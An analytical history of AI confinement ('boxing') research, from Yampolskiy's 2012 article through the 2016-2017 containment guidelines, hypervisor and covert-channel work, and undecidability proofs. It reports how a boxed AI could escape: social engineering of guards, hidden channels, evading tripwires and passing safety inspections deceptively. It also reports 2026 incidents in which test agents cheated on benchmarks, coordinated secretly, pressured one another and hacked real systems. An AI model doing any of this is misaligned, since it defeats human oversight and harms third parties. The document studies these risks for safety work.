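Philosophers were the first audience for the confinement article, because it appeared in a symposium on Chalmers's singularity paper. In his *Introduction* (2012), Uziel Awret traced the symposium to a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where he and Chalmers agreed that Chalmers's talk on the singularity would suit a special issue. Awret became guest editor, and the commentaries filled two issues of the journal. Yampolskiy's article was one of fourteen in the first issue.

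In his one sentence on the article, Awret called it a "detailed and well-reasoned" analysis of confining an AI to a virtual world. Chalmers replied to all 26 commentaries later in 2012. He called Yampolskiy's commentary "excellent" and thorough, found it especially interesting that the problem had an antecedent in Lampson's work, and wrote that he had little to add.

The reception was warm, but it did little to test the proposal. Neither Awret nor Chalmers discussed the safe questions, the encrypted modules or the claim of verifiable security, and most of the other commentators wrote about other subjects. By Chalmers's count, about twelve of the 26 articles dealt mainly with whether there would be AI or a singularity at all, and about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has little reason to examine how to confine it. Only three articles,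 by Goertzel, Hanson and Yampolskiy, dealt mainly with how to handle a singularity, the topic on which Chalmers admitted his own paper had said least.

### Whether to release a benign AI

Chalmers raised one disagreement. Yampolskiy held that the keepers should never release the AI, even if they had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers was not sure. He thought it "probably inevitable" that someone would eventually produce an unconfined AI+, in which case it would presumably be better for the first one to be benign.

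His argument depends on timing. Suppose, for illustration, that the keepers are 80 per cent confident that their AI is benign, that a rival's unconfined AI would have a 30 per cent chance of being benign, and that whichever gets out first determines what happens to everyone. The keepers should release theirs if the rival is a week from finishing, but if the rival is ten years away, they should spend most of that time trying to raise their confidence above 80 per cent.

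The keepers also need some way to reach 80 per cent, and correct answers of A or B are little evidence that the AI is friendly. Those who follow the protocol most strictly will therefore have the least evidence for the decision Chalmers wanted to leave open to them.

Chalmers raised a related worry in his reply to Goertzel, who had proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would prevent anyone from building further AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers argued that a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary system will probably exist by the time the nanny is ready. He did not apply this argument to confinement, but it carries over to some extent, because confinement also takes extra work, and a laboratory that skips it can spend that effort on making its machine more capable.

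Chalmers's reply to the philosopher Jesse Prinz bears more directly on leakproofing. Prinz had suggested that if we live in a simulation, our creators will probably destroy us before we become intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers answered that superintelligent beings would probably run most of their simulations unobserved, millions at a time, and gather statistics at the end. He thought the greatest danger of leakage came from simulations that somebody watches, so unobserved ones might pose little danger to their creators.

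This softens his earlier claim that a truly leakproof world would be pointless. The makers could learn something useful from a summary without watching the inhabitants. But the summary is still an output, and inhabitants who guessed what it recorded could try to influence it. If the makers decide in advance to record a single yes-or-no statistic for each run, the output is close to Yampolskiy's restricted answers, although a million runs would produce a million such answers.

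### Heylighen's objection

In the same issue, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made the opposite objection to confinement in his article *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*. According to Awret's summary, Heylighen regarded the brain as inseparable from its immediate environment. He expected an AI confined to a virtual environment to have greatly diminished abilities, and thought nobody could simulate senses that evolution had refined over hundreds of millions of years.

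If Heylighen was right, an AI confined in the box would never become intelligent enough to escape or to serve as the superintelligent oracle that Yampolskiy hoped for, so people would have little reason to consult it.

Chalmers answered that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, builders can supply both by putting the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or by simulating its physical and cultural surroundings along with its brain. Heylighen had argued that values need a rich environment and suggested that a lack of them might slow an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that this worry disappears for an AI that has such an environment.

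Putting the AI in a robot or in a simulation with a realistic human culture works as a defence of the singularity, but it makes confinement harder. A robot that moves among people is not confined, and the simulation gives the AI the information about people that Chalmers himself had wanted to keep from it. A less detailed simulation would reveal less, but the resulting AI might be useless.

Later systems have shown that a machine can do a great deal without a body. The language models that out-argued champion debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had learned mainly from text, which counts against the strongest reading of Heylighen's claim. But that text was a huge amount of human writing, so the models learned from a rich environment rather than a poor one. Nobody has shown that a system could become a useful oracle on human problems while knowing almost nothing about humans.

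### The press and the Catch-22

The proposal reached a wider public in March 2012, when Jeremy Hsu wrote about it for InnovationNewsDaily. NBC News Clone reproduced his text as *Humanity Must 'Jail' Dangerous AI to Avoid Doom, Expert Says*, and Hot Air reposted it. Hsu described the box as a virtual prison and illustrated the danger with Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. His account was otherwise reasonably fair. He explained the multiple-choice answers and listed cruder precautions, such as keeping the AI off the internet, slowing its processor, resetting it regularly and cutting its power. He warned that nobody knew for certain whether any of them would work.

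Hsu's examples of social engineering are more worrying than the religious guard and his scripture. An AI might offer a guard immortality or the return of dead relatives, or threaten to do terrible things to him once it "inevitably" escaped. The threat could work even on a guard who doesn't want to free the machine, because if he believes another guard will eventually give in, the safest course for him is to be the one who helped. Chalmers's case for releasing a benign AI assumes that an unconfined machine is coming anyway, and the same assumption would help a hostile AI frighten its guards.

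Yampolskiy told Hsu that confinement research faced a Catch-22: "until we have fully developed superintelligent AI we can't fully test our ideas", but people need working security measures to develop such an AI safely. His "best bet" was to practise on AI systems below human level and update the measures as AI became more capable.

The advice is sensible, but the tests are much better at showing that a box is bad than that it is good. If a subhuman system escapes, a more capable one with the same opportunities almost certainly could too. But keepers who see a thousand subhuman systems fail to escape learn only that such systems rarely do. They learn very little about a machine that can think of an attack none of those systems tried. The results are less useful the more capable the next system is than those tested. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, keepers can repair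 the box between generations. In the intelligence explosion that Good predicted, the increases in capability might be too large, and there might be no time for repairs.

In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described two further obstacles. First, a general intelligence is useful almost everywhere, so its owners will want to use it in many different environments, and testers will struggle to build a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted software) that represents them all. Second, a program may work out that passing a safety inspection serves its goals, and so choose actions that make it look safer than it is. MIRI added that this deception requires no human motive, only planning that identifies a human misconception as useful. Confining a subhuman system that cannot plan in this way gives its keepers no practice at confining a system capable of such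 deception.

Readers on LessWrong focused more on the quality of the reporting than on the Catch-22. One complained that the coverage seemed to present AI boxes as a revolutionary idea, used pictures of evil fictional AIs, and suggested that a superintelligence might develop psychic powers. Another blamed the journalists for bringing magic into the subject. A third pointed out, citing the article's section on pseudoscientific attacks, that the idea of psychic powers came from Yampolskiy. Hsu had reported it accurately, but it distracted at least some of the readers best placed to discuss the rest of the proposal.

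The same forum thread contained the objections to safe questions and a complaint that the article was cautious but "not nearly cautious enough". The complaint is a little unfair, since Yampolskiy meant only to buy time and had written in the article that long-term, secure confinement was unlikely to be possible, though this was not clear from the headline about jailing AI to avoid doom.

### The Oxford oracle

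Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom were studying nearly the same machine at Oxford. Their paper *Thinking inside the box*, on controlling and using an oracle AI, appeared in *Minds and Machines* in 2012. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that oracles are "not particularly safe", because people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering and may become dependent on the machine. It adds that oracles are still "strictly safer than general AIs", and that their keepers can add many more layers of precaution.

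The Oxford and Louisville proposals differ on who communicates with the AI. Yampolskiy wanted experts to vet every question in advance and unintelligent programs to handle all contact with the AI. The dangers on the Oxford list mostly concern people who hear the oracle's answers and may be deceived by them.

The Oxford definition does not by itself limit what people may ask, so an oracle could supply the full design of a new drug, whereas Yampolskiy's oracle could only say which of two existing candidates to test first. The Oxford version would be far more useful, but it carries every risk that Vinge feared from "helpful advice".

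The proposals differ most on motivation. The Oxford argument begins from the fear that a superintelligent system would direct the future according to "possibly flawed goals or motivation systems". Yampolskiy's definition covers an AI with any goals, and he applies the same restrictions whatever those goals are. This is an advantage when the keepers know nothing about the machine's goals. If they later find a reliable way to give an AI good goals, they can let an Oxford-style oracle say more, but Yampolskiy's protocol has no provision for trusting such an AI.

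The claim that an oracle is "strictly safer" than a general AI is strong, but there is a good argument for it. A general AI can do everything an oracle can, so a general AI with the same goals and keepers could cause any disaster that an oracle could cause by talking. This argument covers only single machines, though, and people may run more machines if they think them safe. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a general AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and an oracle has a 5 per cent chance. If the laboratories that would have risked one general AI run three oracles instead, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to about 14 per cent. The same problem affects any box that is good enough to reassure people.

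### Confinement as a temporary measure

Yampolskiy next assessed confinement in a long survey of responses to AGI risk, which he and Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher, circulated in 2013. They replaced the five classes of his 2011 survey with three: action by society, external constraints and internal constraints. The last two follow Chalmers's division. They found that many proposals had serious problems or seemed to have limited effectiveness, but they listed confinement, regulation and merging with machines among those that deserved further study for the short term.

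That is a recommendation for research, and one of the two people making it had proposed a box himself, so it adds little independent support. The inclusion of regulation is more interesting, because Yampolskiy had argued in 2011 that bans on AI development would not work. Regulation need not mean a ban, so the two positions are compatible. Regulation also addresses a weakness in the original case for restriction, which is that boxing a machine in one laboratory does nothing about unboxed machines elsewhere.

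Bostrom gave boxing a similar place in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He classed it as a form of *capability control*, which limits what a system can do, as opposed to *motivation selection*, which shapes its goals. He considered capability control at best a temporary aid, because people will eventually have to know how to give a superintelligence acceptable goals unless they intend to confine it forever.

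At least on Chalmers's reading, Yampolskiy intended to confine a superintelligence permanently, so he could reject Bostrom's condition. But he had also written that long-term confinement was unlikely to succeed. If both statements are right, nobody should run a superintelligence for long, however it is confined. Its operators could ask it a few questions and switch it off, or someone could find the permanent solution that Yampolskiy hoped to gain time for. Bostrom's position is easier to defend because he did not propose relying on weak confinement permanently.

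Bostrom also suggested catching an untruthful oracle by building several slightly different ones and comparing their answers. This works well against honest mistakes. If three oracles each get one in ten yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only one question in a thousand.

It is less reliable against lies. Three hostile oracles with the same aim might give the same false answer without exchanging a message, much as the programs in Schroeder de Witt's paper can settle on a damaging fact without discussing it. The oracles would therefore have to differ in their goals, and slight differences in design may not be enough. Yampolskiy's restricted answers would make this problem worse, because a question with only two possible answers has only one false answer, so the oracles would not have to agree on which one to give.

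### Computer security researchers

The 2012 article was partly an appeal to computer security specialists. In 2014, MIRI used their field to argue for starting work on AGI safety early. It pointed out that researchers had studied covert channels successfully for decades before anyone saw them used in the wild. It took a few similar examples from an interview with Roger Schell, whom it introduced as an internationally recognised professor of engineering practice at the University of Southern California. Schell had also suggested reasons why long-term security work remained uncommon. MIRI concluded only that nobody should dismiss early work on AGI safety before doing some basic research.

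The precedent supports that conclusion but does not remove the Catch-22. When Lampson described covert channels, the computers he was worried about already existed. Anyone with an account on a shared machine could have tried the file trick, though no attacker had yet used it. In 2012, the superintelligence that researchers wanted to confine did not exist.

Confinement had a small place in MIRI's plans. MIRI divided AGI safety research into *requirements*, which meant specifying how a safe system should behave and building simplified models of it, and *verification*, which meant developing tools to check that real systems meet their specifications. It listed restrictions on an oracle's output under requirements, and there cited Yampolskiy's warning that an AI that does not help to regulate itself may use its problem-solving abilities to find loopholes in its restrictions. MIRI did mostly requirements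 work, partly because fewer people were doing it. The engineering that a box would need, such as hardware and software designed from scratch for high assurance, fell under verification, where MIRI relied on other people's tools.

There is little sign that security researchers took up the problem in these years. Much later, *Guillotine* (2025) proposed isolating malicious AIs with specially designed hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines and keep them apart. It refers readers to Yampolskiy's article for an overview of what "philosophers and AI researchers" had written about AI boxes, then claims to be, to the best of its authors' knowledge, the first paper to explain AI confinement at "a fine-grained *systems* level". One of its mechanisms prevents the processor cores that run a model from altering memory that holds executable code or the model's weights, the numbers it learned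 in training. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy had published guidelines for containers eight years earlier, so the claim to be first depends on how much detail counts as fine-grained. Even so, it is striking that systems researchers could still make that claim thirteen years after the Louisville article, and that they counted the article as philosophy or AI research.

Schroeder de Witt mentioned Yampolskiy's article too, but built on Lampson's note, which he credited with a profound influence on computer security. Two papers are a small sample of a large field, but there are other good reasons to expect that few security researchers read the article in 2012.

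Yampolskiy published *Leakproofing the Singularity Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem* (2012) in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which few people who design operating systems read. The publisher's keywords for the paper are "AI Confinement Problem", "AI-Box", "Hazardous Intelligent Software", "Leakproof Singularity" and "Oracle AI", so a specialist searching for new work on covert channels, sandboxes or information flow would probably have missed it.

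The other reason is that security researchers had nothing to attack, because nobody had built the box or the AI. They make their reputations by breaking systems or defending them from attack. Yampolskiy told Hsu that research on AI prisons could have side benefits for cybersecurity and cryptography. But his protocol took its encryption and its account of channels from those fields, and its main contribution to them was a more capable adversary that did not yet exist.

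## From a confined oracle to containers for testing AI, 2016 to 2026

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), which Yampolskiy wrote with James Babcock of Cornell University and János Kramár of the University of Montreal, helped turn confinement into something that security engineers could start building. It is about how to build a container in which developers can test an AGI safely and get trustworthy results, even if they know neither its motives nor its abilities. The paper cites and draws on Yampolskiy's 2012 article, but for a new purpose. The oracle's keepers in the 2012 article already have a superintelligence and want answers from it, while the developers in the 2016 paper want to find out what an untested program does.

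### A machine that plays Mario

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy expected the first AGI to be an experimental system with some bugs. They imagined one trained to play *Super Mario Brothers* only to get a high score. It would explore the game thoroughly and find the programming errors, which would be as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours. Human players have already used such errors to run their own code inside a game, which lets them reach the maximum the four-byte score field can hold, 2^31 − 1, or about 2.1 billion.

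If the software around the game can register a larger number, the AGI has a reason to break out of the game too. It would then be running code on a real server, and each of its two escapes would have raised its score enormously. It might discover the internet, and other games of Mario "suffering from low scores".

This AGI leaves the box because it can get a higher score outside, not out of malice or a desire for freedom. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy expected many test systems to develop similar aims, such as controlling the test environment or, as MIRI had already warned, passing tests for properties they lack. This makes Yampolskiy's Catch-22 worse, because the tests needed to find out whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

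They set six requirements for a container:

- It prevents unintended inputs and outputs, including radio interference and data left over from earlier tests.
- It protects log files and debugging information, so that developers see what the AI really computed and not what it wants them to see.
- It supports tripwires, which are checks that shut the AI down when something looks wrong. The AI must not be able to remove them or study them in detail.
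- It makes runs reproducible, so that developers can repeat suspicious behaviour and examine it.
- It allows a secure reset to a pristine state, which means that the AI must never be able to rewrite the software built into the hardware.
- It isolates simultaneous tests from one another.

Yampolskiy's 2012 definition covers only the first and last of these, which restrict where information can go. The other four mostly concern whether developers can trust what they observe, which an oracle's keepers also need to know.

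### Layers with known holes

No available software met all six requirements, so Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy proposed combining several imperfect barriers. The first is the programming language. A program that never calls a network function should not be able to open a connection, but common languages permit memory errors that let an attacker run other code. Operating systems can restrict which files and resources a program uses, and virtual machines can keep it away from the real hardware, but researchers were still finding security flaws in both.

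The remaining barrier is an air gap, meaning no physical connection to other networks. It hinders developers, who may create a connection themselves to work around a technical problem. It also doesn't protect the logs. According to the slides for *The AGI Containment Problem*, developers will run all AGI experiments on networked computers "so developers can get work done", and will probably settle for routers that restrict the traffic.

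Graphics processors, which do much of the computing in modern AI, were a particular worry because they share memory with the host computer but lack the protections of an ordinary processor. The slides quote a former Nvidia developer who estimated that one to two million lines of driver code deal with the hardware alone, too many to check by hand.

The layers help less if they tend to fail together. Suppose there are four layers and one AI in ten can break each. If the failures are independent, only one AI in 10,000 gets through all four. But an AI that breaks the first layer because it is generally good at finding flaws may break the others too, in which case the figure stays near one in ten. The containment plan therefore also includes intrusion detection, which could let developers shut the AI down after it breaks one layer and before it reaches the next.

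### The 2017 guidelines

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) divided containment into seven subproblems: modelling the threat, balancing security against usability, choosing mechanisms, managing sensitive information, accounting for human factors, designing tripwires and preventing one failure from bringing down the whole system. They reported that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think any of these products would ever contain a machine more intelligent than people.

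They therefore called containment a tool for developing AGI with more lasting safety properties. One is value learning, where the AGI learns what people value and promotes it. Another is corrigibility, where it helps its makers correct it, or at least does not resist. They wrote that an AGI with both "would not need to be contained". This was a large change from 2012, when Chalmers understood Yampolskiy to say that the keepers should never release even an AI they believed to be benign.

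The guidelines cover information entering the container in more detail than the requirements do. Facts about the staff, books on psychology or salesmanship, and manuals for the container's own software could all help an AGI escape. Secrecy is more practical here than in ordinary security, because the developers control everything the AGI learns from. But value learning needs information about human preferences, which an AGI could also use to manipulate people. Babcock and colleagues expected value learning to weaken secrecy and left the conflict for later research. Developers have since trained language models on vast amounts of human writing, so little of this secrecy remains.

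Their advice on people is more practical. Only a few employees need direct contact with the AGI, so a laboratory can select and train them carefully. The AGI might still get a message to someone else, who could do something seemingly harmless, such as plugging in a cable without knowing what it connects. Developers may also ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false alarms.

### What happened to safe questions

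Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy graded containment by how much it burdens developers. *Light* containment is about as much trouble as using a software library, *medium* containment noticeably slows the work or the AI, and *heavy* containment severely restricts what developers can do with the AI. They classified safe questions as heavy containment.

| In the 2012 article or press coverage of it | In the 2016 and 2017 papers |
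|---|---|
| Legitimate and covert channels | Kept, as the requirement to prevent unintended inputs and outputs |
| Social engineering | Kept, with limits on conversation that depend on the AI's intelligence |
| Virtual machines, no internet, regular resets | Kept, with published flaws and a stricter standard for resets |
| Keeping information from the AI | Kept, but in conflict with value learning |
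| Escape through unknown physics | Mentioned as unlikely, and less pressing than ordinary software flaws |
| A confinement authority | Replaced by developers who set the policy |
| Safe questions with restricted answers | Kept only for heavy containment |
| Homomorphic encryption | Kept only for heavy containment |

Safe questions lost their central place when the purpose changed to testing, because a tester has to see what the AI does. An AI playing Mario that can press any of eight buttons sixty times a second outputs up to 480 bits a second, while the answer to the question about the two cures is one bit. The Mario player's output goes to a game rather than a person, so the immediate danger is a flaw in the game's software. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes limiting an AGI to a few multiple-choice questions as effective at stopping it from talking its way out, but too harmful to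 the AGI's usefulness and development. A laboratory that accepts this limit may also fall behind a competitor that doesn't.

The 2017 guidelines still claim that Yampolskiy's limits on communication would keep even a superintelligent AI from tricking an operator into doing something dangerous. This claim is too strong, because a hostile AI can choose the worse of two permitted answers. The guidelines also recommend that the system securely shuffle the yes-or-no answers before releasing them, presumably so that the AI cannot encode a message in their order. But people must match each answer to its question to use it, so the AI can still influence each decision.

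Yampolskiy did not abandon the older project. In his 2022 essay on containment he again offered a protocol meant to buy time.

### Confined programs that cooperate

In 2025 *Guillotine* carried the engineering approach further. Its hypervisor can watch everything going in and out of an AI model, restrict the model or cut it off. Physical disconnection is a last resort, and the law would require dangerous models to run on such a system. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, gave the motive that many proposed AI safety policies have no robust technical means of enforcement. The design relies on a separate detector to recognise misbehaviour, so its value depends heavily on how well that detector works. It also deals with models already trained and in use, whereas Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy worried about the tests beforehand.

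Schroeder de Witt, whose June 2026 note shows how one leaked bit can do great harm, also considered what cooperating programs can achieve. He supposed that an old proprietary program, which nobody can afford to rewrite, calculates the bill in Lampson's example. The customer can then check only that the bill looks plausible. She can still put an upper limit on the leak, the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages, but he argued that this need not limit the harm that the service and its owner do together.

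For example, two rival shops might use pricing programs, with a joint price rise profitable only if both raise prices on the same day of the year. If each program picks a day at random, they coincide one year in 365. A nine-bit message naming the day would let them coincide every time. If a regulator blocked all messages, they could still coincide, because both programs could choose 1 January as the obvious date. If the rise is profitable only in some years, and only one program can detect which, that program needs to send the other just one bit a year.

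Limiting the number of bits still helps somewhat. As with Yampolskiy's restricted answers, a single bit can at most double the programs' chance of success, compared with a receiver that guesses the bit at random. If that chance starts at 1 in 365, doubling it does little damage, but programs that share an obvious date start with a much higher chance.

Schroeder de Witt thought that Lampson's two remedies, closing covert channels and reducing their capacity, are much less effective against agents that have learned their behaviour through training. Nobody has a complete specification of what such an agent will do, so nobody can certify that it has no hidden channel. Agents that learn to cooperate can settle on any of many equally good conventions, depending on accidents of training, so an outsider who cannot repeat the training generally cannot predict which one they will use. Sufficiently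 capable agents could also hide messages from any monitor with realistic computing power, if they share enough knowledge and the channel has enough randomness. He recommended designing systems so that undetected communication cannot cause unacceptable harm.

This argument is not a proof, and some of its assumptions have better support than others. Schroeder de Witt cited several studies in which language models converged on shared conventions, but he described the evidence that models can set up secure hidden channels for themselves as preliminary. He also argued that greater capability helps the agents more than it helps their overseers, because overseers mostly gain better monitoring and narrower channels. That claim is less convincing while agents still leave readable messages, as they did that summer at OpenAI.

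### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning platform. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages in total, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

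The outside investigation makes the account more credible, but it was narrow. According to Axios, the investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research said that the published version omits information the investigators considered important, and that they did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. Readers have to rely largely on OpenAI for the weeks before 7 July.

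OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motives resembles the Mario story. The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding solutions online. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They continued because they had read about the test and inferred that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

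Several of the 2016 requirements were not met. The tests were not isolated from one another. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May. An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board. Rebuilding the affected service happened to erase the board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. An alert exposed their activity on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

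These delays count against Schroeder de Witt's pessimism about monitoring, at least for now. There were many messages, many of them in readable English, and OpenAI later found signs of the behaviour in the agents' written reasoning. A better monitor might have caught it in May, although OpenAI improved its monitor with hindsight, so the later search makes detection look easier than it was. The incident supports his concern about agents that coordinate without permission, but it did not test his main claim, which is about channels that carry only a few bits.

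After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The company blamed a "configuration error" that gave the models access to the open internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

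Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest case to April, about three months before the review began. Paganini (2026) reported in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that the review covered 141,006 test runs. If each incident occupied a single run, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of them.

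Mexico Business News reports that all three models mistakenly assumed they were still inside a simulation. Under Yampolskiy's definition, these cases are still escapes, because information crossed the boundary without authorisation. In ordinary language, though, it would be odd to say that a prisoner had escaped if the guards had left the door open and he thought he was still in his cell. Paganini reports that the three models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real, so the mistake may not explain each case equally well.

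### What the 2012 article anticipated

Yampolskiy had expected a confined program to study the defences around it and find attacks its keepers had not planned for, and the OpenAI agents did this. He had also put social engineering first among the ways it might escape. No agent seems to have needed to persuade a human guard, but something similar happened between agents. One agent stopped because it judged that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents can be open to manipulation when they do not consistently distrust one another's goals.

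The article did not prepare its readers for many agents pooling their discoveries, or for failures by systems well below superintelligence. The main model in the OpenAI incident was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The article also described an AI determined to escape, while these agents were trying to get a better test result. Yampolskiy's 2011 survey came closer, since it described a machine that carries out an order literally and harmfully. The prediction about networked computers in the 2016 slides was also good, since OpenAI had turned off direct internet access for some tasks but the models still needed a way to install software.

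Limiting the models to safe questions would have prevented all of these incidents, because an AI that can only answer A or B cannot attack a computer. It would also have made the tests impossible, since testers cannot measure how well a model breaks into systems without letting it try.

The Louisville article's influence on the containment papers of 2016 and 2017 is well documented. The sandboxes and network restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic are standard security tools, so their resemblance to Yampolskiy's proposals doesn't show that he influenced either company. After the incident, OpenAI announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access, stricter alignment requirements and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

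## Arguments that confinement cannot be guaranteed, 2016 to 2026

In 2011 Yampolskiy defended research on restricting AI partly because nobody had proved it hopeless. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) claimed to have such a proof, arguing that the limits of computation make containment impossible in principle.

The earlier version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* took the problem from Bostrom's book and cited nothing by Yampolskiy. The journal version (2021) added his 2012 article, citing it for the idea of limiting an AI to yes-or-no answers and quoting his view that nobody should let an AI out of the box "regardless of circumstances". The proof did not change between versions and does not draw on the Louisville work.

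### A harm checker that would know too much

The proof is about *Turing machines*, idealised computers with unlimited memory that can run any program an ordinary computer can. A program T given an input I either *halts* (finishes) or runs for ever. For example, a program that counts down from ten halts, but one that keeps adding one to a number does not. The *halting problem* is to find a single procedure that always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program halts on any given input. A problem is *decidable* if a procedure exists that always finishes and gives the correct answer in every case.

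Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. In the usual modern version of the argument, someone who had such a procedure could use it to write a program Q. Q reads the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program halts when given its own text. Q then does the opposite, running for ever if the result is yes and stopping if it is no. When Q is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure is wrong.

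Alfonseca and colleagues described a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, as its input and can act on the world. To contain it, people need a strategy that stops it when they have reason to predict that running R on D will harm humans, and lets it run otherwise. The strategy depends on a function, Harm(R, D), that returns "true" if the run would harm humans and "false" if it would not. The proof that no such function exists goes as follows:

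1. Suppose that Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and afterwards calls HarmHumans, a routine that does some harm and finishes.
3. T harms nobody, since a Turing machine has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm only if it gets as far as HarmHumans, which happens only if T halts on I.
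4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. "True" means that T halts on I, and "false" means that it runs for ever.
5. Harm has now solved the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

A perfect harm checker would have to settle open problems in mathematics. For example, T could test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to prove that no such number exists. A program that runs T and then hurts somebody is dangerous only if T stops, so the checker would settle the question by correctly reporting whether that program is dangerous.

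To extend this theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assumed that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine, that the world can present it with any input such a machine could receive, and that the superintelligent machine's language contains HarmHumans. They concluded that the containment problem is *incomputable*, meaning that no single algorithm solves every case of it.

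### All programs and one program

The argument received a lot of press attention, and many summaries presented it as proof that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, objected to this reading. It traced the core of the argument to Henry Rice, who showed in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. But engineers want to know about the particular program they are building. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

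CSER gave the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. A slightly longer program, closer to an oracle, could read a question of at most 200 characters, count the letters, and print A if the number is even and B if it is odd. Anyone can see that it will finish and print a single letter, whatever the question. Even HaltHarm can be checked if it is changed to stop running T after 1,000 steps and do harm only if T has finished by then, because a checker can run T for 1,000 steps to see whether it finishes.

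Real computers all have limits of this kind because their memory is finite. With a fixed input, a program must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat for ever, so in principle a checker could always find out which. This is little help in practice, because even a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The obstacle to checking a real AI is its size and complexity, which the theorem does not measure.

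Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with *busy beavers*. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on its tape, among those with the same number of internal states that start with a blank tape and eventually halt. No algorithm identifies it for every number of states. In 2021 mathematicians did not know the answer even for five states. The record-holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine beats the record-holder. People can therefore settle particular cases of an undecidable problem, but this one took decades, and a modern AI is vastly more complicated than a five-state machine.

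CSER also rejected the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, since its makers could design it not to. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, yet nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle. This is less reassuring now that companies give their models tools for writing and running code, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Such a model can start a program that nobody has examined, though its operators can still limit how long the program runs and what it can access.

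In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy agreed that Alfonseca and colleagues had proved their claim "only for arbitrary programs". But he thought people would have to deal with an arbitrary program anyway, because safety-minded researchers were unlikely to build the first general AI. He put their chance at about 1 per cent, since a leading machine-learning conference attracts more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100. If they were ten times as productive as their colleagues, the chance would rise to about 9 per cent, leaving a 91 per cent chance of an AI that nobody designed for safety.

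Workshop attendance is a poor measure of who will build the first general AI. The argument also uses "arbitrary" in two senses. In Rice's theorem, the word means that a procedure must work for every program. An AI built by careless people is still one particular program, and the theorem does not rule out verifying it. The argument is stronger if Yampolskiy means only that careless people will build something too opaque to verify in practice.

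### Whether the theorem is about boxes

The theorem concerns a guard who has to predict what a program will do. A box limits what the program can do, so its keepers don't need to make that prediction. For example, nobody can foresee every move of a strong chess program, but the software that runs the board can reject illegal moves, so the program will never move a rook diagonally.

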